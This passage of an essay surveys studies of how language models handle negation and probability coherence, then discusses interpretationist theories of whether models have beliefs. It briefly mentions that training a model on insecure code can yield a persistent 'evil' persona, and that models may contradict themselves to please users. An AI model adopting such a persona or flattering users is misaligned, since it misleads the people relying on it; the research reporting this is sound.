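Yoon, Lim and colleagues ran the largest recent test, published in October 2026 as *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions from six existing datasets about general facts, fictional worlds and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a reasonable answer. After removing questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, they had 105,048 pairs and kept about half for the final evaluation.

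Each model answered the two versions of each question separately. Yoon and colleagues counted only cases where the model answered the original question correctly, and checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
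| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 therefore changed its answer in 60.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%. Both are commercial models from 2026, while Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Gemma 3 from 2025. The Llama and OLMo figures leave out the image questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

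When models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. So "not" clearly had some effect. But the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this relationship varied. One would expect the opposite if the models used what they knew to work out which answer to avoid.

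### How the models produce an alternative

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They found that information about the negation first reaches the tokens that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. "Not" shifts the activation at this last token in a similar direction whatever the question. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

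In later layers, the shift makes some attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then promote particular cities, such as Paris.

These neurons tend to favor the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. A model that favors "Paris" will usually be right when asked what is not the capital of Spain, but it may also say "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset, models gave the same answer with and without "not" more often when the correct original answer was also their usual answer under negation.

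The same process seems to run more weakly when the model fails. When Gemma changed its answer, one attention head's share of attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When Gemma repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Strengthening both the suppression and the promotion of alternatives changed about 42% of the repeated answers. This is good evidence that the process matters, but it doesn't fully explain the link with confidence. The retrieval pathways that Yoon and colleagues identified did not support the original answer more strongly in the failed cases.

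They also trained Gemma to make a larger correction when its original answer was more confident. On the datasets not used for training, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 37%. The training seems to have improved how Gemma handles negation without changing the factual information stored in the model.

### What the odd questions measure

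People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost anything would be a correct answer. Someone who heard it might assume the speaker had made a mistake and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. A model that answers "Madrid" could be doing something similar. Its answer commits it to the claim that Madrid is not the capital only if it took the question literally.

This explanation probably doesn't cover everything. One of the datasets uses unfinished statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which have no obvious conversational purpose for a model to infer. Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated its original answer in 49.0% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 56.4%. Completing the Chiesa statement with "association football player" makes it false. The weaker suppression in failed cases also looks more like incomplete processing of "not" than a guess about what the user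 meant.

Yoon and colleagues do not say in their description of the evaluation whether the models could reason before answering. Their analysis of the mechanism concerns answers that begin immediately after the prompt, and they give only one result per model, so the experiment can't show how often a model would account for the "not" if it reasoned first.

Even if a model reads the question with "not" literally and answers "Madrid", its belief about Spain's capital has not necessarily changed. By design, every model in these cases had just named Madrid as the capital when asked directly. The simplest explanation is that the model has one belief about the capital and handles one of the two questions badly.

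### Judging a claim and its negation

True-or-false questions are a closer test of belief because the model has to accept or reject a specific claim. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) uses pairs such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds". It counts a model's answers as coherent if they are opposite, even if both are wrong, so coherence measures how the model handles negation separately from what it knows about birds. But such pairs are contraries, which can both be false, so a model could consistently answer "False" to both about a part that only a few birds have.

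*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) deals with a related problem in tests of logical reasoning. The model judges whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and separately whether its negation does. If the premises settle neither, it should reject both. The measure therefore penalizes only excess acceptance:

violation = max(0, p + n − 1)

Let p be the probability that the model answers that the conclusion follows, and n the probability that it answers that the negation follows. A model with p = 0.2 and n = 0.1 has a violation of 0, but so does a model that answers "no" whatever the question. The paper therefore also tracks p + n, which measures how often the model answers that either one follows.

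Small models that return probabilities still handle negation poorly. In November 2026, Feng ran groups of checks on 21 such models. The models did worst on the group that required the probabilities of "yes" to a question and to its negation to sum to 1.

Larger models now pass similar checks almost every time. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models read short records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and estimated probabilities in separate conversations. When the possibilities were mutually exclusive and covered every case, each model's probabilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

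A harder check required the models to combine several probabilities. In one problem, the correct probability that a newspaper is a careful source is 0.258. A textile plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability should therefore be:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash compared each model's direct estimate with the result of this calculation on the model's own numbers. The two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller or cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did clearly worse.

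He also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from stable but incompatible ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of its inconsistency. A substantial part of Gemini's inconsistency persisted across all three wordings, so it is more likely to reflect a real conflict between judgements.

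### When every answer gets near-certainty

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found much larger failures with a set of tests called CoherenceBench. Its sum-to-1 test covers rival answers to the same question rather than a statement and its negation. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 model, and after each answer asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The probabilities of the different answers should have summed to 1. On average, the sum was off by 5.055, about as far off as if the model had been almost certain of six incompatible answers.

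The model rated its confidence in each answer right after giving it, without seeing the others, and the rating was nearly always close to certain. A tendency to express confidence in whatever it has just written would explain this result, so the ratings don't show that the model believed six incompatible things.

Matta and colleagues therefore also measured confidence by how often the model gave the same answer across the 16 samples. These frequencies sum to 1 automatically, but they can violate other laws of probability. For example, a two-step question can't be easier than its second step with the answer to the first supplied, but the model was more confident on the full question 31% of the time.

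They attribute these violations to the model rather than to the measurement. By their own reasoning, attributing the violations to the model requires a measure that doesn't change when the question is reworded, but this one changed by 0.163 on average. This attribution also assumes that variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the answer. The 31% shows that these frequencies can't serve as coherent credences, but it doesn't show that they reflect incoherent credences in the model.

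### Probabilities that don't match decisions

Another way to test whether a reported probability expresses a belief is to see whether the model acts on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this with medical diagnosis in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (February 2026). They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

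Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. If that number is all it believes about the illness, it can't tell the ill patients from the healthy ones, so it should diagnose both groups at the same rate. If it diagnoses the ill patients at a higher rate, its decisions must draw on information that the reported number doesn't include. This argument works for any preferences about wrong diagnoses, including unusual attitudes to risk, as long as any randomness in the decisions is unrelated to who is ill.

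All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. In that sense, no rational agent could have believed the reported probabilities and made those decisions. The failures were often mild, though. Knowing whether the patient was actually ill usually improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 17%, and in several cases by less than 1%. The largest improvement was 22.8%, for DeepSeek R1 on children with fever.

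Some of this may come from noise in the reported numbers. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, a model's probabilities typically varied by around 0.1. If a model had a stable belief but reported it imprecisely, its decisions would contain more information than any single report, and it would fail the test. The result is evidence against taking each number literally, but the number may still be a rough expression of a belief.

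Yamin and colleagues also found that the models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities were not consistently better at following the laws of probability. A model's probabilities can therefore pass a consistency test but predict its decisions poorly, or fail the test but predict them fairly well.

### Moral advice that flips with the wording

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. The commercial models were mostly from late 2025. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, in a separate conversation, with "He should not rob the store".

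| Models | Agreed that someone should act | Agreed that they should not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models mostly disagreed with both statements. "Should" and "should not" are contraries, so these answers could be consistent if they reflected the view that the action was allowed but not required. Human coders read 198 responses from across the models and found only one that expressed this view.

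*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) describes a small model that disagrees with "They should NOT rob the store" as "effectively endorsing robbery".

The human coding suggests this conclusion is too strong. Of the responses counted as endorsing the action, 38% did not really endorse it, and most of those gave reasons against it. The reasoning contradicted the stated decision in 32% of the coded responses from the small models, compared with under 5% of those from the commercial models.

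Averaged over all 16 models, the forced choices imply that support for the action rose from about 28% to about 42% when "not" was added, but Elkins and Chun estimate from the human coding that it fell from 34% to 26%. Their estimates are rough because the coded sample was small, but much of the apparent reversal seems to come from the format. The models had to give their decision before their reasons, and the prompt did not explain what "agree" referred to.

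### A pull towards "no"

Questionnaires for people often include reversed items to catch respondents who agree with everything. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, July 2026) used a similar method on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, in 1.35 million trials covering 20 moral dilemmas.

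His basic measure is the probability that a model supports the action when "yes" means support, minus the probability that it does so when "no" means support. A consistent model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning.

To find out why, Huang varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Of Sonnet 4.5's score, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the last option. With neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to reject whatever was proposed.

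GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse. It looked nearly consistent without reasoning, scoring only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this in the ordinary test. A model can therefore pass a yes-or-no consistency test because two biases cancel out.

These biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and mostly disappeared where it had a clear view. Huang measured those views separately by asking the models to rate each course of action on several scales. When the models stated a decision in their own words, 97.5% of their responses were clear enough for two other models to classify, and the decisions largely matched the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). The models therefore usually had a fairly stable stance even when their yes-or-no answers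 were inconsistent.

### Whether reasoning or scale removes the failures

Reasoning usually helps, but it doesn't remove every failure. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Huang's test from −0.91 to about −0.21. In Elkins and Chun's study, Grok 4.1's largest difference in apparent support between wordings was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Two of the wordings in that comparison are more complicated and change more than the "not".

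GPT-5's decisions also matched its reported probabilities better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. For heart disease, knowing who was ill improved predictions of its decisions by 16.4% with minimal reasoning and 4.2% with high reasoning. For crying infants, the improvement fell only from 14.8% to 11.5%, so a clear mismatch remained.

Longer reasoning does not always make a model's answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the most coherent models in Potash's study, used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and was less coherent on average. When the same model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent. All of these models did some reasoning, so these results don't conflict with the gains from reasoning over answering immediately.

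With reasoning set to "low", Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of Huang's trials. A study that describes a model as reasoning should therefore report how much reasoning it produced, as well as the setting.

The evidence on scale is weaker. Repetition under negation fell from 60.9% to 37.4% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, but Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the largest Gemma. Elkins and Chun found only a loose relationship between size and stability, and Huang found that neither size nor release date predicted which biases a model would have. However, the strongest models now almost never fail on simple sums of probabilities, at least when they can reason and the question supplies the relevant information.

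### Three kinds of failure

These failures fall into rough groups by what goes wrong between the question and the answer, although a single result can have more than one cause.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | How to check for it | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the question | The model answers a question other than the one asked | Express the negation differently, or ask the model to restate the question | "Madrid" as an answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
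| Answering habit | The format or wording of the options pulls the answer one way | Change the labels and their order, or ask for a decision in free text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering "no" to both approving and opposing |
| Conflicting commitment | The model makes stable judgements that can't all be right | Test whether the conflict survives rewording and affects decisions | Possibly Gemini 3.8 Flash's incompatible probabilities |

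Inconsistent answers bear directly on belief only when they come from conflicting commitments. A model that misreads "not" is expressing a view about a different claim, and one that says "no" out of habit may not be expressing a view at all. Either gives us reason to distrust the answer as a report of what the model takes to be true. An interpretationist would also ask how much these tendencies affect the model's wider behavior.

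Current models respond to negation at least some of the time. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the worst in Yoon and colleagues' test, changed its answer in 29% of cases. Misreading negation would matter more if a model always did it, because that model would have no attitudes to negated statements and so would fail even the weakest version of the requirement.

It is harder to show that a model has conflicting commitments. Gemini's persistent errors involve probabilities that it would have to combine, not a statement and its negation, and people who understand each part of such a problem can also combine them incorrectly. To show that a model accepts both a claim and its negation, researchers would need to find the same conflict across different wordings and formats, then check whether it remains when the model considers both answers together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes a version of this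 comparison for forecasting questions by asking for related probabilities both in separate chats and within one chat.

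## Interpretationist accounts of belief

When a model says "yes" both to a question and to its negation, how much that counts against its having beliefs depends on what a belief is. For interpretationists, to have beliefs is to behave in a way that beliefs explain well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that the explanation must also treat the system as rational. On this view, there is no fact about what a system believes beyond the best explanation of everything it does. Because rationality is part of the definition, interpretationism seems to be the theory on which contradictory answers should matter most.

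### How an interpreter finds beliefs

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know. She can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. Kurt, for example, holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. This suggests the sentence means that it is raining, but only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he thought it was sunny whenever it rained, the same observations would suggest the sentence means that it is sunny. Kurt holds a sentence true because of what it means and what he believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

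Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and uses that assumption to work out what the speaker's words mean. Davidson argued that the interpreter has no alternative, because if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely consistent and true, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or that its sounds mean anything. Part of his reason was that a belief gets its content from its connections to other beliefs. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he asked whether people who shared none of our beliefs about the earth, such as that it circles a large, hot star, would be thinking about the earth at all.

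In his own "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis started from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked what determines Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Two of his principles are that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behavior rational, and that they should be the ones he ought to have, given the life he has lived. Lewis's version of charity allows for more error than Davidson's, because someone with misleading evidence ought to end up with some false beliefs. It also seems to suit language models better, because a charitable interpreter should expect a model to share a misconception that its training text repeats.

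Daniel Dennett's version is more practical. In "True Believers" (1981), he explained that we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act rationally. People predict a chess program's moves this way without reading its code. Dennett counts anything as a believer if this method predicts its behavior reliably and in detail.

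In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs are not mere fictions. A pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every item. His example was an image of black and white bars, made of dots, with varying amounts of random noise. When few dots are wrong, "bars, except for these dots" is a short description. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes as long as a list of all the dots, and there is no longer a pattern. In his view, beliefs are patterns of this kind in behavior, so a believer can make some mistakes, but not too many.

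### Why coherence enters

Suppose a man pours his coffee onto the floor every morning. He may want a wet floor, or he may want to drink coffee and believe that floors are cups. If we can assign him any beliefs and desires we like, everything he does will be rational. Lewis made this point in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and concluded that an interpreter must also prefer reasonable attitudes to perverse ones.

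Wilder, a computer scientist who studies how language models make decisions, draws the same conclusion about models. Sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can make any behavior look rational, so he sees no way to avoid some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe, even though people never fully meet such standards. Predictability alone doesn't justify attributing beliefs, since a system can be perfectly predictable without having any.

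*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which Wilder co-wrote, contains a mathematical version of this point. It represents a model's belief about a case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, by a single number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, it assumes that:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here a_j = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as ordering a test, and logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)). The number α_j sets how readily the model takes the action, and β_j sets how strongly its belief affects this. Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief must make the action more likely. Without restrictions like this, one number could encode any behavior, since its decimal places could list the model's answers.

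Consistency under negation would be another restriction on signs. A stronger belief that the patient has kidney disease should make the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether she has it, and less likely when asked whether she doesn't. If an analyst could choose the sign for each question after seeing the answers, a model that ignored "not" would fit the equation as well as one that responded to the word correctly.

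### The argument for requiring consistency

These ideas support an argument that a believer must be consistent under negation:

1. To attribute the belief that p, an interpreter needs behavior that fits p better than it fits not-p.
2. Assent to p fits p better, and assent to not-p fits not-p better.
3. If a subject assents to both, and nothing else it does favors either, the interpreter has no reason to attribute either belief.
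4. There are no facts about belief beyond what the best interpretation attributes, so the subject has neither belief.

Most philosophers could accept the first three steps, but only an interpretationist is likely to accept the fourth, because other theories allow that the subject has a belief its behavior doesn't reveal.

Negation also seems more basic than other logical relations. To believe that the mug is on the desk is to rule out that it isn't there. A subject that never treated one claim as ruling out another would not be taking the world to be one way rather than another. It would be strange to credit such a subject with complicated reasoning about the mug.

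The argument has a gap, though, because a speaker can assent to a sentence without believing what an interpreter takes it to mean. W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson built on, proposed in *Word and Object* (1960) that we identify a foreign word for "not" by whether adding it turns short sentences that speakers accept into ones they reject, and vice versa. By this test, if someone regularly accepts sentences both with and without a certain word, that word does not mean "not" for them. Accepting both is therefore better evidence that we have mistranslated the word than that the speaker holds contradictory beliefs.

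An interpreter can often attribute a model's inconsistency under negation to a misunderstanding of language rather than to its beliefs. Suppose a model accepts "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" but explains the seasons correctly and calculates the length of a year from the earth's orbit. The best overall interpretation is that it believes the earth orbits the sun and misread one sentence, because the principle of charity applies to the whole pattern of behavior, in which correct answers far outnumber the wrong one.

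This defence needs limits, or no inconsistency would ever count against belief. Current models mostly use "not" correctly in their own writing, so they don't plausibly mean something else by it. More plausibly, they sometimes process it badly. But if a conflict persists after rewording and also appears in the model's behaviour, that explanation fails too, and the interpreter should start to doubt that the model has the beliefs.

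### How much consistency is enough

Nobody's beliefs are fully consistent, and Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that nobody's could be. Checking a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table takes one line for every combination of true and false, so 138 independent beliefs need 2¹³⁸ lines. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than 20 billion years.

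Requiring no consistency would be just as bad, since we could then predict nothing by attributing beliefs. Cherniak's compromise was to require that a believer sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. "Sometimes" and "some" are vague, but the condition excludes a subject that never corrects any contradictions, even obvious ones.

In "Feasible Inferences" (1981), Cherniak argued that a believer must be able to make some inferences, but that there is no particular inference it must be able to make. This counts against requiring a minimally rational believer to get negation right, even though limited computing power can't excuse the failure when the truth table for a sentence and its negation has only two lines. Negation is easy for us, but another kind of mind could find it harder than things we find difficult. Language models may be an example, since some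 write working programs but still answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" incorrectly.

A model can also recognise that two claims conflict without handling the word "not" well. It might reject "Paris is in Japan" because it accepts "Paris is in France", and plan a trip accordingly, yet give poor answers about where Paris is not. This seems to be enough for minimal rationality. A believer must treat some claims as excluding others, but negated questions test only one way of expressing that.

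Like Worsnip's account, Cherniak's condition is about correcting inconsistencies, so both give a reason to show a model its two contradictory answers before counting the contradiction against it.

### Whether models reach the baseline

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider two reasons why an interpretationist might deny that models have beliefs. The first is that models only produce text, which hardly looks like action. They reply that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with economic games. In one, ChatGPT proposed how to split some money with another player, and offered more if it had previously been the player receiving the offer.

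They call the second reason, instability, potentially the most serious threat. A small change in wording can change a model's behavior a lot, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to a single goal. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps the instability is superficial, and the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things to different people without believing them.

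The second reply could explain almost any contradiction, so it needs to make testable predictions. If a model contradicts itself to please people, its answers should change with what each user seems to want. That might explain some contradictory moral advice, but it doesn't easily explain contradictory answers to plain factual questions, where the user has shown no preference.

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the problem is built into how language models work. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that a model is unsure which of three hypotheses about their probabilities is right:

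| Hypothesis | Probability the model gives it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose someone asks the model about A, B, and "A or B" in separate conversations, and each time it gives the most probable answer. It says 30% for A and 40% for B, following the first hypothesis. For "A or B" it also says 30%, because the other two hypotheses both imply that figure and together have a probability of 0.6. If it bets at these prices, it will buy $100 bets on A and on B for $30 and $40, and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, so it loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

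Goldstein accepts that believers can be somewhat incoherent. He imagines an organism that maximises its expected utility 95% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, and says that an interpretationist can plausibly credit it with beliefs and desires. People can also be irrational and still have beliefs, because particular biases explain their irrationality. But he argues that a language model fails because it follows its token probabilities, not because of noise or biases, and that these probabilities explain what it does better than beliefs and desires would. Models may therefore fall below the baseline of coherence that belief requires.

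His argument, however, predicts surprisingly few inconsistencies under negation. It assumes that token probabilities respect meaning, so that the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?" A model that always gave the most probable answer would then never contradict itself on such a pair. Its probability estimates for A and not-A would also sum to 100%, because the most probable answers to both questions would come from the same hypothesis, and a hypothesis that gives A 30% gives not-A 70%.

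In Goldstein's setting, contradictions under negation arise only if the model samples its answers according to their probabilities. If it answers "yes" to A with probability q, it will give the same answer to A and its negation with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is 48% when q is 0.6, 9.5% when q is 0.95, and about 2% when q is 0.99. Sampling therefore can't explain why some models repeat an answer under negation more often when they are more confident. Those failures violate the assumption that token probabilities respect meaning.

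The claim that token probabilities are the better explanation is also open to doubt. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. They would still miss something real, because they wouldn't see that the broker could have placed the same order with different movements. Similarly, token probabilities determine each answer a model gives, but they don't show what its answers to different questions have in common, which attributing a belief to the model might do.

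*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests whether a single number per case can predict a model's answers about that case. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The researchers inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate in an area or a way of framing decisions that the researchers had not used to fit the prediction equation. Allowing two numbers per case made no detectable difference.

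This is close to what Dennett's account requires, since one number accounts for many separate answers. It is good evidence that capable models are well above any reasonable baseline, at least for single decisions about one uncertain fact. The prompts varied the decision and its framing rather than adding "not" to the question, so this isn't direct evidence about negation. Goldstein treats the extent of the incoherence as an open question and suggests that being coherent as often as humans are might be enough.

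### Coherence as a norm for some models

Hofweber and colleagues instead treat consistency as a norm of rationality, not as part of what credence is. They define a model's credence in p by how readily it assents to p, so a model that readily assented to both p and not-p would have a high credence in each. The norm is that assent to not-p should match dissent from p. They think it can apply to models that developers have trained to be truthful, models that learned from text chosen for its truth, and models connected to the world by a camera.

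They support the norm for credences with a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose we penalise each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p incur a penalty of 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if p is true, and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. Changing them to the consistent pair 0.55 and 0.45 lowers these penalties to 0.405 and 0.605 respectively. Joyce proved that for any inconsistent credences, there are consistent ones with a lower penalty whichever statements are true.

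An interpretationist can accept the norm but not the definition of credence. Saying "yes" when asked about p is only one piece of behavior, and the model's other behavior might suggest that it doesn't believe p. Taken alone, the definition would also allow a model to have a credence of 0.9 in every statement and in its negation. Davidson thought that a subject this inconsistent had no beliefs.

Even where the norm applies, a violation is hard to interpret. Developers usually train a model to predict inconsistent text before they train it to be truthful, so a model that contradicts itself may be failing to be truthful or successfully predicting inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling these explanations apart would require training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

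### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a way to discuss these questions without settling what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief in the same way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new term. Someone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness, for instance, can still agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

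The term "quasi-belief" avoids the dispute about real belief, but attributing quasi-beliefs still requires consistency. Bizarre quasi-beliefs can rationalize any behavior as easily as bizarre beliefs can, so an "appropriate scheme" has to favor coherent quasi-beliefs. Chalmers accepts that inconsistency will prevent models from having quasi-beliefs in some areas. He thinks that a core of consistent behavior is enough to attribute many others, and that current models have such a core.

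Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. The consistency requirement partly answers this objection. ELIZA looked for keywords, so it could reply to "My mother is kind" and "My mother is not kind" with the same request to hear about the user's family. Its behavior favored neither claim, so there was no quasi-belief about the mother to attribute. Most interpretationists hold that desires make sense only alongside beliefs. If so, ELIZA's quasi-desire looks doubtful too.

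### The network and the character

In one conversation a model can play a medieval astronomer who denies that the earth orbits the sun, and in another a modern astronomer who asserts it. If we interpret the network, meaning the trained weights that produce both conversations, we find a contradiction, but each character may be consistent when interpreted separately.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review candidates for what has the beliefs, if anything does, including the model itself, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona it adopts. Chalmers favors conversation threads, which can continue even if the company switches to another model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for whatever we can predict well by attributing coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, without dividing the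 system too finely. They don't think the model as a whole qualifies.

The warning about slicing matters because treating each answer as coming from a separate believer would remove every contradiction, but we could not use any believer's beliefs to predict more than its one answer. Positing separate believers is reasonable when the prompt asks for different characters, but not when the same default assistant answers a question and its negation in two otherwise identical conversations, as in most tests of negation. If conflicting answers were enough reason to divide the assistant in two, any behavior would count as consistent.

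Asking both questions in one conversation tests the character more directly. Goldstein agrees that his argument does not limit coherence in this case, since the model's earlier answers are in its context and it can adjust later ones to fit. But he wonders whether such an agent has coherent beliefs or has incoherent ones and sticks to its first answer. Asking the two questions in both orders would be one way to find out. If the first answer always determines the second, regardless of the order, the model's consistency is little evidence of what it believed beforehand.

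Experiments so far suggest that beliefs belong partly to the network and partly to the conversation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each reasoned about the same case several times and gave several probability estimates after each line of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which line of reasoning came before them. Beliefs inferred from one line of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, but usually less well than beliefs inferred from the same line.

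Characters can also persist across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe how training a model on insecure code can give it a broadly coherent "evil" persona that appears in unrelated contexts. Such a persona could have consistent beliefs across thousands of conversations, even if the network can also produce other personas that disagree with it.

### Two models compared

Suppose that two models both do well on 100 true-or-false questions. On the negated versions, half of which are true, the first model gets 95 right and the second gets 50. The first model also acts in line with its answers. When it manages someone's files, for example, it says that "The backup has not finished" is true and waits before deleting the originals.

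We can describe the first model's answers as "it knows these facts and understands 'not', with five exceptions". There are about 75 million ways to choose five questions out of 100, so identifying the exceptions takes 27 binary digits, while listing whether each answer was right takes 100. Because the first description is shorter, the pattern is real in Dennett's terms. The model may still have beliefs even about the five facts it got wrong, if its other answers and its actions fit those beliefs.

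For the second model, identifying 50 exceptions could take 97 digits, which saves almost nothing. But this holds only if the errors have no pattern of their own, and a score of 50 can come about in several ways:

| The second model's answers | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong at random | These answers express no beliefs, though its other behavior may |
| "False" every time | An answering habit |
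| Right whenever the question has "not", wrong whenever it has "n't" | It knows the facts and misreads "n't" |

If the second model guesses when asked whether the backup has not finished, but always waits for the backup to finish before deleting the originals, the best interpretation is that it keeps track of the backup but can't handle the negated question. If it also deletes the originals at random, whether or not the backup has finished, its behavior favors neither belief, and an interpretationist should attribute neither.

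No score between 50 and 95 is the threshold for having beliefs, because a model's answers are only part of the evidence. There would probably be more reason to attribute beliefs about the facts to a model that got 70 right and reliably acted on those facts than to one that got 95 right but didn't act on its answers at all.

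## Representationalist accounts of belief

An interpretationist looks at everything the file-managing model says and does to decide whether it believes that the backup has finished. A representationalist also needs to know what happens inside the model. On this view, the model has the belief only if some internal state represents the backup as finished and, for that reason, tends to make the model do things like delete the originals.

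### Content and role

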